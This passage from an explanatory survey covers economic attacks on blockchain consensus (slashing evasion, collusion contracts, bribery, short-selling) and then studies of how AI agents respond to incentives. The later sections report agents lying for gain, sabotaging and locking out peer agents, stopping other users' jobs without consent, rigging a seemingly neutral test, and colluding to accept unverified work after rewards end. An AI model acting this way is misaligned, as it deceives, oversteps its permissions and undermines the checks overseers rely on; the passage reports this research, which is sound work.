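A penalty can also fail because nobody can tell whom to punish, or because the proof arrives too late. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) works out when a protocol can avoid both problems. It considers attacks that make honest participants accept conflicting records, as Ana must to spend her coins twice.

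They call an attack cheap if the attacker suffers no economic loss afterwards, and "expensive due to collapse" if the attacker loses only because everyone does. Nakamoto's argument that fraud would destroy the attacker's own wealth relies on this second kind of loss. So does the more recent idea that Bitcoin's users could respond to an attack by changing the mining puzzle, which would make every miner's specialised machines worthless, whether the miner was honest or not.

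A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if, when prices stay the same, honest participants can always recover what they put in and attackers cannot recover everything they put in after any successful attack. The attackers' loss can be any size under this definition, but it deters them only if it exceeds what they gain.

The first result is that no protocol can meet both conditions against an attacker with half of the resources, whether coins or computing power, if honest members may go offline without notice. This holds even if all messages arrive promptly.

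Suppose Ana and Ben hold half of the stake in the ledger, and Carla and Dev hold the other half. Any of them may go on holiday, so the ledger has to keep working when only two are present. Ana and Ben stop talking to Carla and Dev and make entries between themselves, as though the other two were away. Carla and Dev hear nothing, assume that Ana and Ben are away, and keep making entries in good faith. Later, Ana and Ben publish their version, which conflicts with Carla and Dev's.

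A newcomer now sees two ledgers, each signed by one pair, and nobody has signed two conflicting entries. A rule that took Ana and Ben's stakes would also take them if they were honest and Carla and Dev had faked the silence, because the messages would be the same. The protocol must either leave the attackers unpunished or risk punishing honest people. This rules out targeted punishment in Bitcoin and in proof-of-stake systems that just follow the longest chain. If an attacker has less than half of the resources, Bitcoin's ordinary defences prevent the conflict, so there is nothing to punish.

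Ethereum tries to avoid this situation by gradually draining the deposits of validators who stop voting while the chain cannot finalise blocks. Budish and colleagues see this penalty as a way to enforce the assumption that honest validators stay active.

Their second result keeps that assumption but lets messages take an unpredictable time to arrive. An attacker with a third of the resources can then escape punishment. Suppose Dev has left and Ana, Ben and Carla each hold a third of the stake. Ben cheats while messages between Ana and Carla are delayed. He acts toward each of them as if he had heard nothing from the other. The ledger has to keep working when a third of the stake is silent, so Ana and Ben confirm one set of entries while Carla and Ben confirm another.

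Both sets can include Ben's request to withdraw his deposit. When the delayed messages arrive, Ana and Carla can prove that Ben signed both versions, but he has already withdrawn the money. If he has also sold his coins, he loses nothing when their price collapses.

*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide from the Ethereum project, describes a similar attack. An attacker with 34 per cent of the stake votes for two rival chains and manipulates message timing so that half of the honest validators see one chain first and half see the other. Each chain then has 34 plus 33 per cent of the votes, just enough to become final. The guide says that the attacker would necessarily lose its whole stake. Budish and colleagues' argument implies that this is true only if proof of the double vote spreads before the attacker can withdraw. Withdrawals must therefore take longer than the longest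 communication delay, which Budish and colleagues see as the justification for Ethereum's long waiting period.

The third result is positive. If honest validators stay active and message delays have a known limit, a proof-of-stake protocol can punish any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake without penalizing honest validators. The limit can be long, perhaps days or weeks, because the protocol needs it only to recover from an attack. It confirms payments at the normal speed of the network, perhaps within seconds. If the network failed, honest validators could still exchange messages within the limit by telephone.

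The proof builds such a protocol from Tendermint, an existing protocol in which a block needs votes from two thirds of the stake. If two conflicting blocks both get that many votes, voters holding at least a third of the stake must have voted for both, and their signatures identify them. Proving guilt across different rounds of voting takes more care, but the evidence is again two sets of signed votes.

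The evidence also has to come out before the attacker can withdraw its deposit. An attacker with less than two thirds of the stake cannot approve a block alone, so at least one honest validator must vote for each of the conflicting blocks. With Tendermint's usual two stages of voting, the attacker could still withhold the decisive second-stage votes until it had withdrawn its deposit. Budish and colleagues therefore add a third stage. An honest validator votes in this stage only after seeing a full set of second-stage votes, which it passes on to the others, so everyone has the proof in time.

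The honest validators then have to agree on a corrected record while the remaining attackers are still voting. Suppose the attackers held 60 per cent of the stake. After slashing removes a third of the total, they have about 27 points left and the honest validators have 40. The honest validators are now a majority, but they fall short of the two thirds that Tendermint needs. The protocol therefore switches to an older and slower procedure, designed by Dolev and Strong, which still works with this many attackers because it relies on the known limit on delays.

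These attackers lose 33 of their 60 points and keep 44 per cent of their deposits, while attackers who start with exactly a third can lose everything. The protocol can guarantee only the same total loss in both cases, because a conflict requires the holders of just a third of the stake to sign twice, and the other conspirators can follow the rules. A fraud worth more than a third of the total stake can therefore still be profitable for a coalition of any size.

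Raising the two-thirds limit would make the system easier to stop. If a block needed votes from 80 per cent of the stake, the protocol could punish attackers who held up to 80 per cent, but a group with 20 per cent could stop the system by not voting. Ethereum resembles the protocol in the proof but does not use its three stages of voting, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

### How conspirators can find each other without risk

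Budish and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls a large share of the stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang show that separate rational validators can find each other before signing conflicting blocks. This counters the textbook argument that such validators would never assemble a large share because each would have to risk its deposit to find the others.

The attack uses a smart contract, a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs automatically. Suppose a chain has 100 validators with equal stakes, and 67 of them can finalise blocks without the rest. Validators who are willing to attack can register with the contract before a deadline. They register by signing a statement of intent, which is not equivocation, so they cannot be slashed for it. If only 60 have registered by the deadline, the contract cancels the attack and they all go back to following the rules. If 70 have registered,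 the attack begins.

The 70 then finalise two conflicting blocks and spend the same coins in both. This leaves plenty of evidence against them, but a slashing penalty is a transaction, and it takes effect only once it is in a finalised block. Until they have withdrawn their deposits, the 70 refuse to vote for any block that contains a slashing penalty. They let all other transactions through, including their own withdrawal requests.

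The threat of losing a deposit does not deter an attack when the validators who would have to carry out the penalty are the ones it is meant to punish. A bank can have a borrower's house seized because the borrower does not run the court. These validators' deposits cannot be slashed before they form a coalition, because they have not yet committed an offence, and by the time they do, the coalition controls the record.

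Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that registering and then following the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every rational validator. No validator needs to know beforehand how many others are rational. If too few are, the attack never starts and everyone gets 0, and no validator can do better by acting differently because one validator alone cannot make the attack start. If enough are rational, each conspirator keeps its full deposit and gains some amount ε, which is the most anyone can get in this game. A validator that stays honest gets 0.

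The result holds for any positive ε, even one coin against a deposit of a million. In the deterrence condition, *p* is the chance of losing the stake, and the coalition has reduced it to zero. The stake needed to deter even a tiny gain grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, and when *p* is zero, doubling every deposit has no effect.

Everyone ignoring the contract is also an equilibrium, since a single registration would achieve nothing. The theorem therefore does not show that validators will attack. But registering costs nothing in this model, so a validator has a reason to register if there is even a small chance that enough others will.

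An obvious countermeasure is to pay conspirators to report each other, as TRAP does. Chung and Liu-Zhang counter this by making each conspirator put an extra deposit into the contract and lose it if any member of the coalition is slashed. The deposit must at least equal the total reward the conspirator could earn by reporting others. If each report paid one coin, a deposit of 99 coins would be enough in a group of 100. TRAP does not face this problem because the coalitions it considers hold less than half of the votes and cannot block the reward or the penalty.

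A designer might instead penalize validators for registering more than one account. Chung and Liu-Zhang's second variant lets validators register through anonymous accounts that nobody can link to them, so a rule that punished a particular validator for an account could also punish an honest validator who had never opened it. To stop one validator from posing as many, the variant requires a deposit of at least 2ε for each account and lets each validator reclaim only one deposit. A validator that opened two accounts could gain at most 2ε from the attack and would lose at least that much in the unclaimed deposit.

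### What the attack leaves out

Chung and Liu-Zhang do not offer their construction as a practical attack. The coalition must be large enough to finalise any two conflicting blocks and to control which transactions go into blocks. In a protocol where blocks need two thirds of the votes, this takes about two thirds of the stake, twice what an attacker needs to cause a conflict when it can also manipulate message delays. Below that level, honest validators still have some influence over which blocks become final, and Budish and colleagues prove that slashing can work in this range. The two papers are therefore compatible. Slashing can punish a coalition with 40 or 60 per cent of the stake under the right network conditions, but it may have no effect on one with 70 per cent.

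The construction also assumes ideal conditions, in which transactions cost nothing, the conspirators' transactions all go through on time, and everyone sees the contract's decision as soon as it is final. A real conspiracy would have to coordinate a large number of validators and keep blocking penalties until the last deposit was withdrawn. A long waiting period would not prevent this, but it would give other people more time to react. They would also have some warning, since the contract is public even when the participants' names are hidden.

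The model leaves out any fall in the value of the currency. With a deposit of 32 coins, a 5 per cent fall would cost a validator the equivalent of 1.6 coins, which is more than a very small ε. That loss would deter a validator whose registration decides whether the attack happens, as when 67 are needed and exactly 67 are willing. But if 70 are willing, the attack would go ahead without any one of them, so each would suffer the fall anyway and do better by joining. Kannan and Deb found this weakness in relying on the price to deter attacks. Budish and colleagues add that there is little evidence that such frauds make a currency's price crash.

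Chung and Liu-Zhang deal only with algorithmic slashing, in which the protocol itself imposes a penalty based on evidence. Their most important omission is enforcement from outside. In social slashing, people outside the protocol decide on the penalty, for example through a court or by agreeing to abandon the attackers' chain and continue from another one. The coalition's votes cannot block such a decision. They also could not block a penalty if an AI agent left its deposit with an independent marketplace.

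Ethereum relies on social slashing against the largest attackers. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* state that the protocol would destroy the stake of an attacker with 33 or 51 per cent of the total, but that "social consensus" would have to do so at 66 per cent. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* puts the point at which the community would have to step in lower, at 51 per cent. The community could remove the attackers' validators or burn some or all of their deposits. It could also return the chain to its state before the attack, when the attackers had not yet withdrawn their deposits, so that these could still be burned.

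For this to work, exchanges, application developers and honest validators would all have to move to the new chain quickly. If the proof consists of double signatures, a newcomer can check later that the punishment was fair. But Kannan and Deb warn that if validators are accused of blocking other people's transactions, a newcomer cannot easily tell a justified punishment from a false charge. Reversing the chain to before the attack also cancels honest payments made since then, and anyone who bought the attackers' coins in the meantime would lose them. According to the Ethereum guide, some of the people who profited from the dishonest chain, perhaps including institutions, are likely to oppose the switch.

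## Can outside profit make it rational to break a system?

To set a deposit high enough, a designer has to know how much an attacker could gain. Most of the gains considered so far came from the system itself, such as extra mining rewards or coins spent twice. Ford and Böhme argue that the designer cannot bound the gain, because an attacker can also profit outside the system from its failure. They conclude that an open system secured only against rational participants is insecure.

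### The argument of 2019

The argument's first premise is that the system is permissionless, even if it charges a modest entry fee. This matters because an anonymous attacker may be anywhere in the world, so the designer cannot count on police or courts to find and punish it.

The second is that the system is not the world's largest economic power. Someone outside it can then raise, at least for a while, as much money as the whole system is worth.

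The third is that the system's security depends on its assumption about behaviour. Participants must be able to take some action that would break the system, or make its failure noticeably more likely, but that the designer expects them to avoid because it would lose them money. If no such action exists, the system is already safe against Byzantine participants and the assumption of rationality adds nothing.

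Given these premises, an attacker can join, behave well until it has built up a position, and meanwhile sell the system's currency short on an independent market. A short seller borrows coins, sells them, and later buys back the same number to repay the lender, so it gains if the price falls. When the attacker breaks the system and the price falls, it loses its deposit but makes more than that on the other market. Anyone watching only the system would see just the loss.

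Suppose a coin trades at $100 and an attacker who breaks the system loses a $1 million deposit. The attacker first borrows 50,000 coins and sells them for $5 million. The attack pushes the price down to $60, and the attacker buys the coins back for $3 million. The $2 million gain on this bet, minus the lost deposit, leaves a profit of $1 million before interest and fees. If the designer raises the deposit to $3 million, the attacker can borrow 100,000 coins and make $4 million on the bet. The designer can't control the size of the bet and may not even know it exists.

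If the attacker loses the original $1 million deposit whether or not the attack works, it profits on average if the chance of success is above one half. Nakamoto's argument that a large holder would not destroy its own wealth fails here. An attacker who owned another 20,000 coins would lose $800,000 on them and still finish $200,000 ahead.

Ford and Böhme show, in what they call a rough and informal sketch, that no deposit is guaranteed to exceed what someone could gain outside the system. They do not show that a profitable bet is always available, since other people must be willing to take the opposite side and able to pay. They also go too far when they treat rational and Byzantine participants as equivalent in open systems. A rational attacker still needs to gain more than it spends, so making attacks more expensive keeps some attackers out.

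They grant several exceptions. In a closed group whose members know each other's identities and have signed contracts, the threat of a lawsuit for very large damages may deter members from attacking the system. A national currency open only to verified citizens could rely on the police. A system might also use rewards only to attract people, and rely for its security on the assumption that most of them behave honestly once they hold a stake.

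### Would the bet pay?

David Rosenthal's blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025) examines a version of the attack that Farokhnia and Goharshady proposed for Bitcoin in 2024. They estimated that the machines needed for a majority of the computing power would cost about $6.77 billion. Yearly trading in Bitcoin derivatives, contracts that let people bet on the price, was more than a thousand times that amount.

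Rosenthal accepts their technical analysis but doubts that anyone could carry out the attack. He considers an outsider who wants 30 per cent of the network after adding their own machines, which can be enough to reverse six blocks if they keep trying for several weeks. The attacker would need about 9.5 gigawatts of electricity and about two years of the main manufacturer's output beyond what existing miners need for replacements. To earn twice their costs from a 20 per cent fall in Bitcoin's price, they would need a short position of about $83 billion, around one and a half times the peak value of all outstanding Bitcoin options in the previous year.

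Holding the position is risky too. Exchanges close a bet made with borrowed money when the price moves too far against it. Rosenthal calculates that in nine of the twelve months of 2025, a short position opened at the start of the month would have been closed this way before the month ended. If the attack succeeded, the losing side might not have enough money to pay, in which case exchanges would cancel part of the attacker's winnings.

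Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, sum up this kind of objection as "technical control is not cashable profit". They estimate that an attack on Bitcoin in January 2026 would have cost $24.1 billion and brought in about $1.02 billion, or roughly 4 cents per dollar spent. Traders who normally offer to buy and sell would notice an unusually large bet and withdraw, so the attacker would destroy the market it needed to profit from. In their simulations, the traders typically noticed after 80 minutes, and none of 10,000 attacks made a profit. Wang and colleagues fitted the simulation to the collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022 and checked it against the same event, so its results are weak evidence. Their trading data are more persuasive, because the attack would need bets to grow by $15.3 billion in a week, three times the largest weekly increase they found between 2020 and 2025.

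However, the $24.1 billion cost assumes that the attacker has to acquire the machines. Rosenthal estimates that a miner who already had 30 per cent of the computing power would probably give up no more than $425 million in rewards while it mined in secret. That is less than the $1.02 billion Wang and colleagues think an attacker could extract. The two estimates rest on different assumptions. The miner's machines would also lose value if the price fell lastingly, and others would notice if 30 per cent of the network's power went missing. Even so, Bitcoin seems less well protected against its own large miners than the ratio of 24 to 1 suggests.

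Smaller currencies are easier targets. Attackers reversed blocks on Bitcoin Gold in 2018 and 2020 and took money from exchanges. The gain from an attack can also grow while a system's defences stay the same. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) points out that Ethereum now carries payments in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. As these payments grow, the gain from reversing them grows too, even if the stake that an attacker would lose does not.

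### Paying others to attack

An attacker with no machines or stake can bribe the people who have them. Ford later studied this approach with Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues in *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023). They wanted an attack that did not need the 2019 argument's financial instruments, which they considered missing or not well established.

Like Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme, theirs recruits participants through a smart contract that cancels the attack if too few register. But this contract runs on a second blockchain, and the attacker funds it with money for bribes. If enough participants register, they must reverse a payment so that the attacker can spend the money again. The contract uses a data feed to check that they have done so and pays each a share of the bribe in proportion to their voting power. Anyone who doesn't comply loses a deposit.

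Suppose a participant normally earns $10 during this period. A successful attack pays $12 to those who join and leaves $4 for those who do not:

| Own choice | Too few others register | Enough others register |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | $10 | $4 |
| Register | $10 | $12 |

Registering is never worse than not registering, and sometimes better. Once everyone has registered, anyone who leaves on their own loses money, so universal collusion is a Nash equilibrium. In the example, a deposit of more than $16 is enough to stop conspirators from disobeying, if breaking the rules alone earns nothing.

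The model assumes a second blockchain whose security does not depend on rational participants, and a data feed that is never wrong. It also leaves out any fall in the currency's value. Zhang and colleagues knew of no such attack on a major cryptocurrency when they wrote. They suggest this may be because coordination is too hard, participants fear a price crash, or some refuse out of altruism. In their view, a secure system needs either police enforcement or a share of participants who stay honest even at a loss to themselves.

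Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, account for the fall in the token's price after a successful attack and find that the outcome depends on the terms of the bribe. If the briber pays participants for breaking the rules whether or not the attack succeeds, honest behaviour is not an equilibrium, because a lone participant can take the money without bringing the system down. If the briber pays only after a successful attack, everyone staying honest and everyone taking the bribe are both equilibria. Slashing can make honesty an equilibrium in the first case, but everyone taking the bribe may remain one too.

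They also find that universal bribery is cheaper to sustain when the attack lowers the coin's price more. Suppose a validator has a deposit of 32 coins worth $100 each, and all the others have taken bribes, so the attack will succeed whatever this one does. If the price then falls to $10, staying honest saves a deposit worth $320 rather than $3,200. Leaving other rewards aside, a bribe of slightly more than $320 is enough, so the price fall that was supposed to deter attackers reduces the bribe they have to pay.

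Some attacks avoid slashing. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote working bribery contracts for Ethereum, where validators had staked about $115 billion. One contract buys votes to replace a block that another validator has just added. The bribed validators vote for an older block and then for the briber's own. This is not equivocation, so they are not slashed. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that bribes of less than 0.09 ETH, about $334, could split the chain in this way. The briber must be due to propose the next two blocks, and enough validators must accept the bribes. By their formula, a briber with a tenth of the stake needs the holders of about 48 per cent of the remaining stake to accept. The attack replaces only a recent block and does not reverse finalised payments.

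*Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes an attack that needs no bribes. Participants with enough combined voting power form a group through a public message, then ignore everyone else and share all the rewards. If seven of ten equal participants do this, each one's share rises from 10 to 14.3 per cent. In the paper's model, the attack is profitable only if the group excludes so few participants that the currency's price does not fall.

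### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In Qubic's 2025 campaign to mine Monero, miners had a financial interest outside the system they were attacking. Qubic reported that it sold the Monero coins it mined, used the money to buy back and destroy some of its own QUBIC tokens, and paid bonuses to its miners. Its miners could therefore care about the price of QUBIC as well as the rewards from Monero.

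Lee and Kim found that Qubic produced an average of 23.4 per cent of all blocks and never had the lasting majority it advertised. Its share approached or passed one half for a few separate hours, but never for a whole day. During the campaign, more blocks than usual failed to enter the final chain, and the chain discarded longer runs of blocks.

The plan was a poor way to earn mining rewards from the start. Honest miners almost never built on Qubic's block when it tied with an honest miner's block, so selfish mining would have been profitable only with more than a third of the computing power. Qubic had about 28 per cent in the periods when it was probably withholding blocks. Over these periods and the gaps between them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4 per cent fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining. The shortfall was worth about $80,000 at Monero's basic reward of 0.6 coins per block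 and the coin's price at the end of the study, though the publicity may have been worth more to Qubic than that.

Lee and Kim raise the possibility of a Goldfinger attack, in which the attacker benefits from damaging confidence in a rival currency. Price movements provide little support for this explanation. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero fell by 1 per cent and QUBIC by 43 per cent, so someone who had bet against Monero for that whole period would have made almost nothing. The campaign therefore shows that miners will join an attack that loses mining rewards, but it doesn't show that sabotage is profitable.

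### Outside payoffs in agent pools

An AI agent's objective comes from its training, its instructions or its operator, so payment from a pool may be a small part of what it pursues, or no part at all. Most pools have no currency that an attacker could bet against, but their decisions matter to somebody.

Suppose a market hires five agents to judge whether a supplier's product is safe, and follows the majority. It pays each agent $2 and holds a $100 deposit from each. A competitor would gain $10,000 in sales from an unfavourable verdict. If it enters three of the five agents under different names and loses all three deposits, it is still $9,700 better off. The obstacles that protect Bitcoin from short sellers would not protect this market, because the competitor profits through its ordinary business and does not need anyone to pay out on a bet.

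An open market of agents from unknown operators meets all three of Ford and Böhme's premises if it relies on payments and deposits for security. Anyone can enter, and many companies could easily afford to lose the deposits.

When several users' agents share a resource, whether the first premise holds depends on who can open an account. A booking service that verifies its customers can ban them or take them to court, so it may qualify for the exception. Outside payoffs are still normal, because users send their assistants to get something that has value to them outside the service. A user whose $1,000 flight would be wasted without a room has good reason to let the assistant break a rule that carries a $50 fine.

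A pipeline with a single operator does not meet the first premise, since no stranger can join. If an agent pursues an unintended goal, its operator, like Ford and Böhme's designer, cannot tell whether the reward for good work outweighs an unknown payoff. But the operator can still read the logs and replace the agent, whatever the agent's goal is.

Identifying operators helps most when the agent does what its operator wants. In the product-safety example, the supplier could sue the competitor for its full losses, which may be far more than the $300 in deposits. But this requires finding out who is behind each agent. Mukherjee, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) argue that no fully decentralised system can verify all at once that users are real people, that they are where they claim to be, and that they are not sharing or faking credentials. They only sketch a proof, and an agent market does not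 need to verify all three facts. It does need a way to tell whether three agents have three different operators, and they consider even uniqueness hard to establish without a central authority, so the market would have to become less open to benefit from the exception.

If an agent acts against its operator's wishes, a lawsuit still gives the operator a reason to test and supervise it, and may compensate the victims. It affects the agent's choice only if the agent cares about its operator's losses or would itself lose something it values, such as the chance to keep running. A designer who does not know whether the agent cares about such losses should count it as Byzantine, even if its operator is a well-known company with a signed contract. Ford and Böhme's exception for participants who become honest after joining could also apply, if training made agents follow the rules even when breaking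 them would serve their objectives better. The market's security would then depend on how well that training had worked, and its payments would mainly serve to attract operators.

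## Do AI agents respond to rewards and penalties as rational players would?

A deposit deters an agent only if the agent would rather keep the deposit than cheat. Cryptocurrency designers can reasonably guess that miners want money. An AI agent's objective is harder to guess because it comes from the agent's training, instructions and memory, which may conflict.

### Where an agent's objective comes from

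Training gives a model its general tendencies. Developers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, which teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Users then give it instructions for a particular task, such as booking a room for less than $200. As it works, an agent also builds up a memory, usually a record of its earlier steps and messages that it rereads before each new step. If the record shows that it approved ten reports after seeing only a summary, it may approve the eleventh the same way, although neither its developer nor its user asked for that.

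A reward stated in a prompt is part of the instructions. Unlike a score during training, a promise of 10 points for each correct answer does not change the model, and the agent has no use for the points. It pursues them only as far as its training makes it act on such promises, and other rules in the same prompt may conflict with pursuing them.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested which stated incentives change agents' behavior. In one of their games, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims the tokens are worth to it, so a copy can get more by exaggerating. When the penalty for a false claim was so high that no copy could gain by lying, five models that reason step by step before answering almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3, the only model that does not reason this way, lied nearly as often as before. In other tasks,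 the prompt only put more weight on a goal the agent already had, which changed its behavior little. The agents presumably learned of both kinds of incentive from text, so the effect seems to depend on whether the text adds a new penalty to the choice.

Some agents ignored the incentive. In another task, an agent sorted 20 emails for a product manager, and its prompt warned that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never held these messages back, whatever the incentive. Llama held back about a fifth of them even when the prompt told it never to let the topic matter. An agent's conduct in one task also does not predict its conduct in another. When Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how often they manipulated others, the rankings for different tasks were almost unrelated.

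A model's stated preferences are not a reliable guide to which rewards will improve its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models rank outcomes consistently but do not write better essays, grant abstracts or translations when offered an outcome they rank highly. Other cues did improve the writing, so the models were capable of better work.

### When users' instructions conflict

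Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model worked on the same codebase. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model they tested.

With every model, the agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. Even the more capable models sometimes used force first. In some Mythos 5 episodes, an agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce.

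These agents had no payment at stake. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the codebase, leaving their own tasks undone. An agent that cared only about its instructions would have had no reason to accept such a truce. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language, so it was still competing for its user, but within limits that its user had not set.

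In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied milder conflicts, in which users could reach a useful compromise. They compared a single agent serving all users with a team that had one agent per user. They used five models and 77 scenarios, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. In the scenarios, researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers wanted their code merged before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered food or booked trips together.

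The table compares the single agent with teams whose members could message one another. The figures for the first two tasks are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they show how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who was displaced.

| Task | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
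| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

Selfishness may not be the explanation. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. But episodes with such interference usually produced more value than episodes of the same scenario without it.

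Many agents failed their own users. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In group orders, someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

Some remedies worked without changing anyone's payoff. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, use information from other callers and make the booking before ending the call. This raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's rate. They also reran failed group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. The request then survived in 73 per cent of Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46 per cent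 in reruns without the block.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of divided loyalties, because the single agent could also see every user's request. Still, fines would have little effect on agents that never act or do not read their messages in time.

### Conduct that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether agents stop breaking a rule when breaking it no longer benefits them. The experiments use a game by Shi and colleagues. In each episode, two agents examine code for bugs, exchange short messages, and accept or reject each other's result.

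An agent may accept its partner's work only if it has seen the complete record of that work. The record never fits into the messages, which hold 200 characters each, so an agent that follows the rules must reject. But an agent earns 10 points if its verdict is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its work is correct. Since the work is usually correct, an agent can expect more points from accepting than from rejecting. Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept.

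Agents new to the game follow the rule at first, even when they lose points by doing so. Without any reward, 15 pairs of each model played ten episodes and never colluded. With the reward, pairs gradually began to collude. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, when each pair had colluded twice. Cahyono then continued each history under different conditions, so that the pairs' pasts could not explain differences in the results. The experiments included 1,325 runs in all.

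The next table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
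| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the reward had stopped, accepting earned nothing. A rational participant breaks rules only for gain, so it would have gone back to rejecting. DeepSeek and Gemini pairs instead kept accepting almost as before, even after a notice that the reward had ended. The dormitory backup system of Aiyer and colleagues relies on members following the rules when cheating brings them nothing extra.

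The penalty results are harder to interpret. With the reward still running, each acceptance without the complete record cost 10 points, so an agent's own verdict was worth:

| Own verdict | Partner's work is correct | Partner's work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 − 10 = 0 | −10 |
| Reject | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting is never worse, and it is 20 points better when the partner's work is wrong. In a side experiment with GPT-6-Luna, 7 of 90 answers were wrong. At that rate, rejecting gains 20 × 7/90, or about 1.6 points per episode on average. A payoff maximiser that understood the penalty and considered only the current episode would therefore have switched to rejecting, though the gain was small.

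An agent that looked further ahead might have kept accepting. If both agents accept, each earns an average of 18.4 points and loses 10 to the penalty, for a net of 8.4. If both reject, each earns 1.6. An agent that expected its partner to answer a rejection with rejections of its own would therefore do better to keep accepting. The penalty would have had to exceed 16.9 points to make accepting together less profitable than rejecting together.

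Agents that received no explanation also had little chance to learn what the penalty was for. If both agents' work was correct, an agent that switched to rejecting ended the episode with 10 points, the same as one that kept accepting. Because the test also lasted only four episodes, it cannot show that the agents ignored a clear incentive. The audit message named both the broken rule and the penalty, and either could explain why GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell to 19 per cent.

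Two smaller experiments with GPT-6-Luna are better tests of whether the model was maximising points. In the first, Cahyono kept the reward but closed the channel, so agents saw no evidence of their partner's work. If 83 of 90 answers are correct, accepting blindly earns 9.2 points on average and rejecting earns 0.8. Yet agents with a history of collusion accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts.

In the second, agents could bid for the complete record. A correct verdict earned 10 points, and an agent willing to accept without the record could expect 9.2, so the record was worth at most 0.8 points to it. Agents with a history of collusion bid 7.2 on average. Agents with no history bid 10.8, which is more than a correct verdict could earn. The agents may not have known how often their partners were right, but a careful payoff maximiser would not make these choices. Cahyono's explanation is that colluding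 agents have come to believe that a summary is sufficient evidence. This would explain why they accept summaries even when there is no reward, yet reject when they receive no evidence.

Replacing one partner after the reward had stopped ended the pair's collusion, because the newcomer always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs always colluded in both cases. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

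Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in all three models, but deleting part of the memory often did not. Deleting past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding, but Gemini still colluded in 45 per cent of episodes and DeepSeek kept colluding as before.

Repairing the channel worked even though the agents kept their memory. Cahyono told the agents that complete records could now get through and planted faults in one agent's work. Its colluding partner accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The rule and the reward both favoured rejecting the work, so the result does not show which one the agents were following.

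These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono saved only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. The agents also reread full transcripts, and agents with summarised memories may behave differently. In a small test with database searches instead of code, telling GPT-6-Luna that rewards had stopped cut its collusion to 1 episode in 25.

The rule was impossible to satisfy, so accepting a summary was a reasonable workaround. Agents might give up plain fraud more readily than a workaround like this. When an auditor asked colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete record had arrived, none of their 60 answers was a lie, even though their partner lost 10 points when they told the truth.

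### Markets and equilibrium play

Agents may behave more like rational players when their task is to make money. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told ten models to maximise their own gains in trading games and varied what each agent knew about the others.

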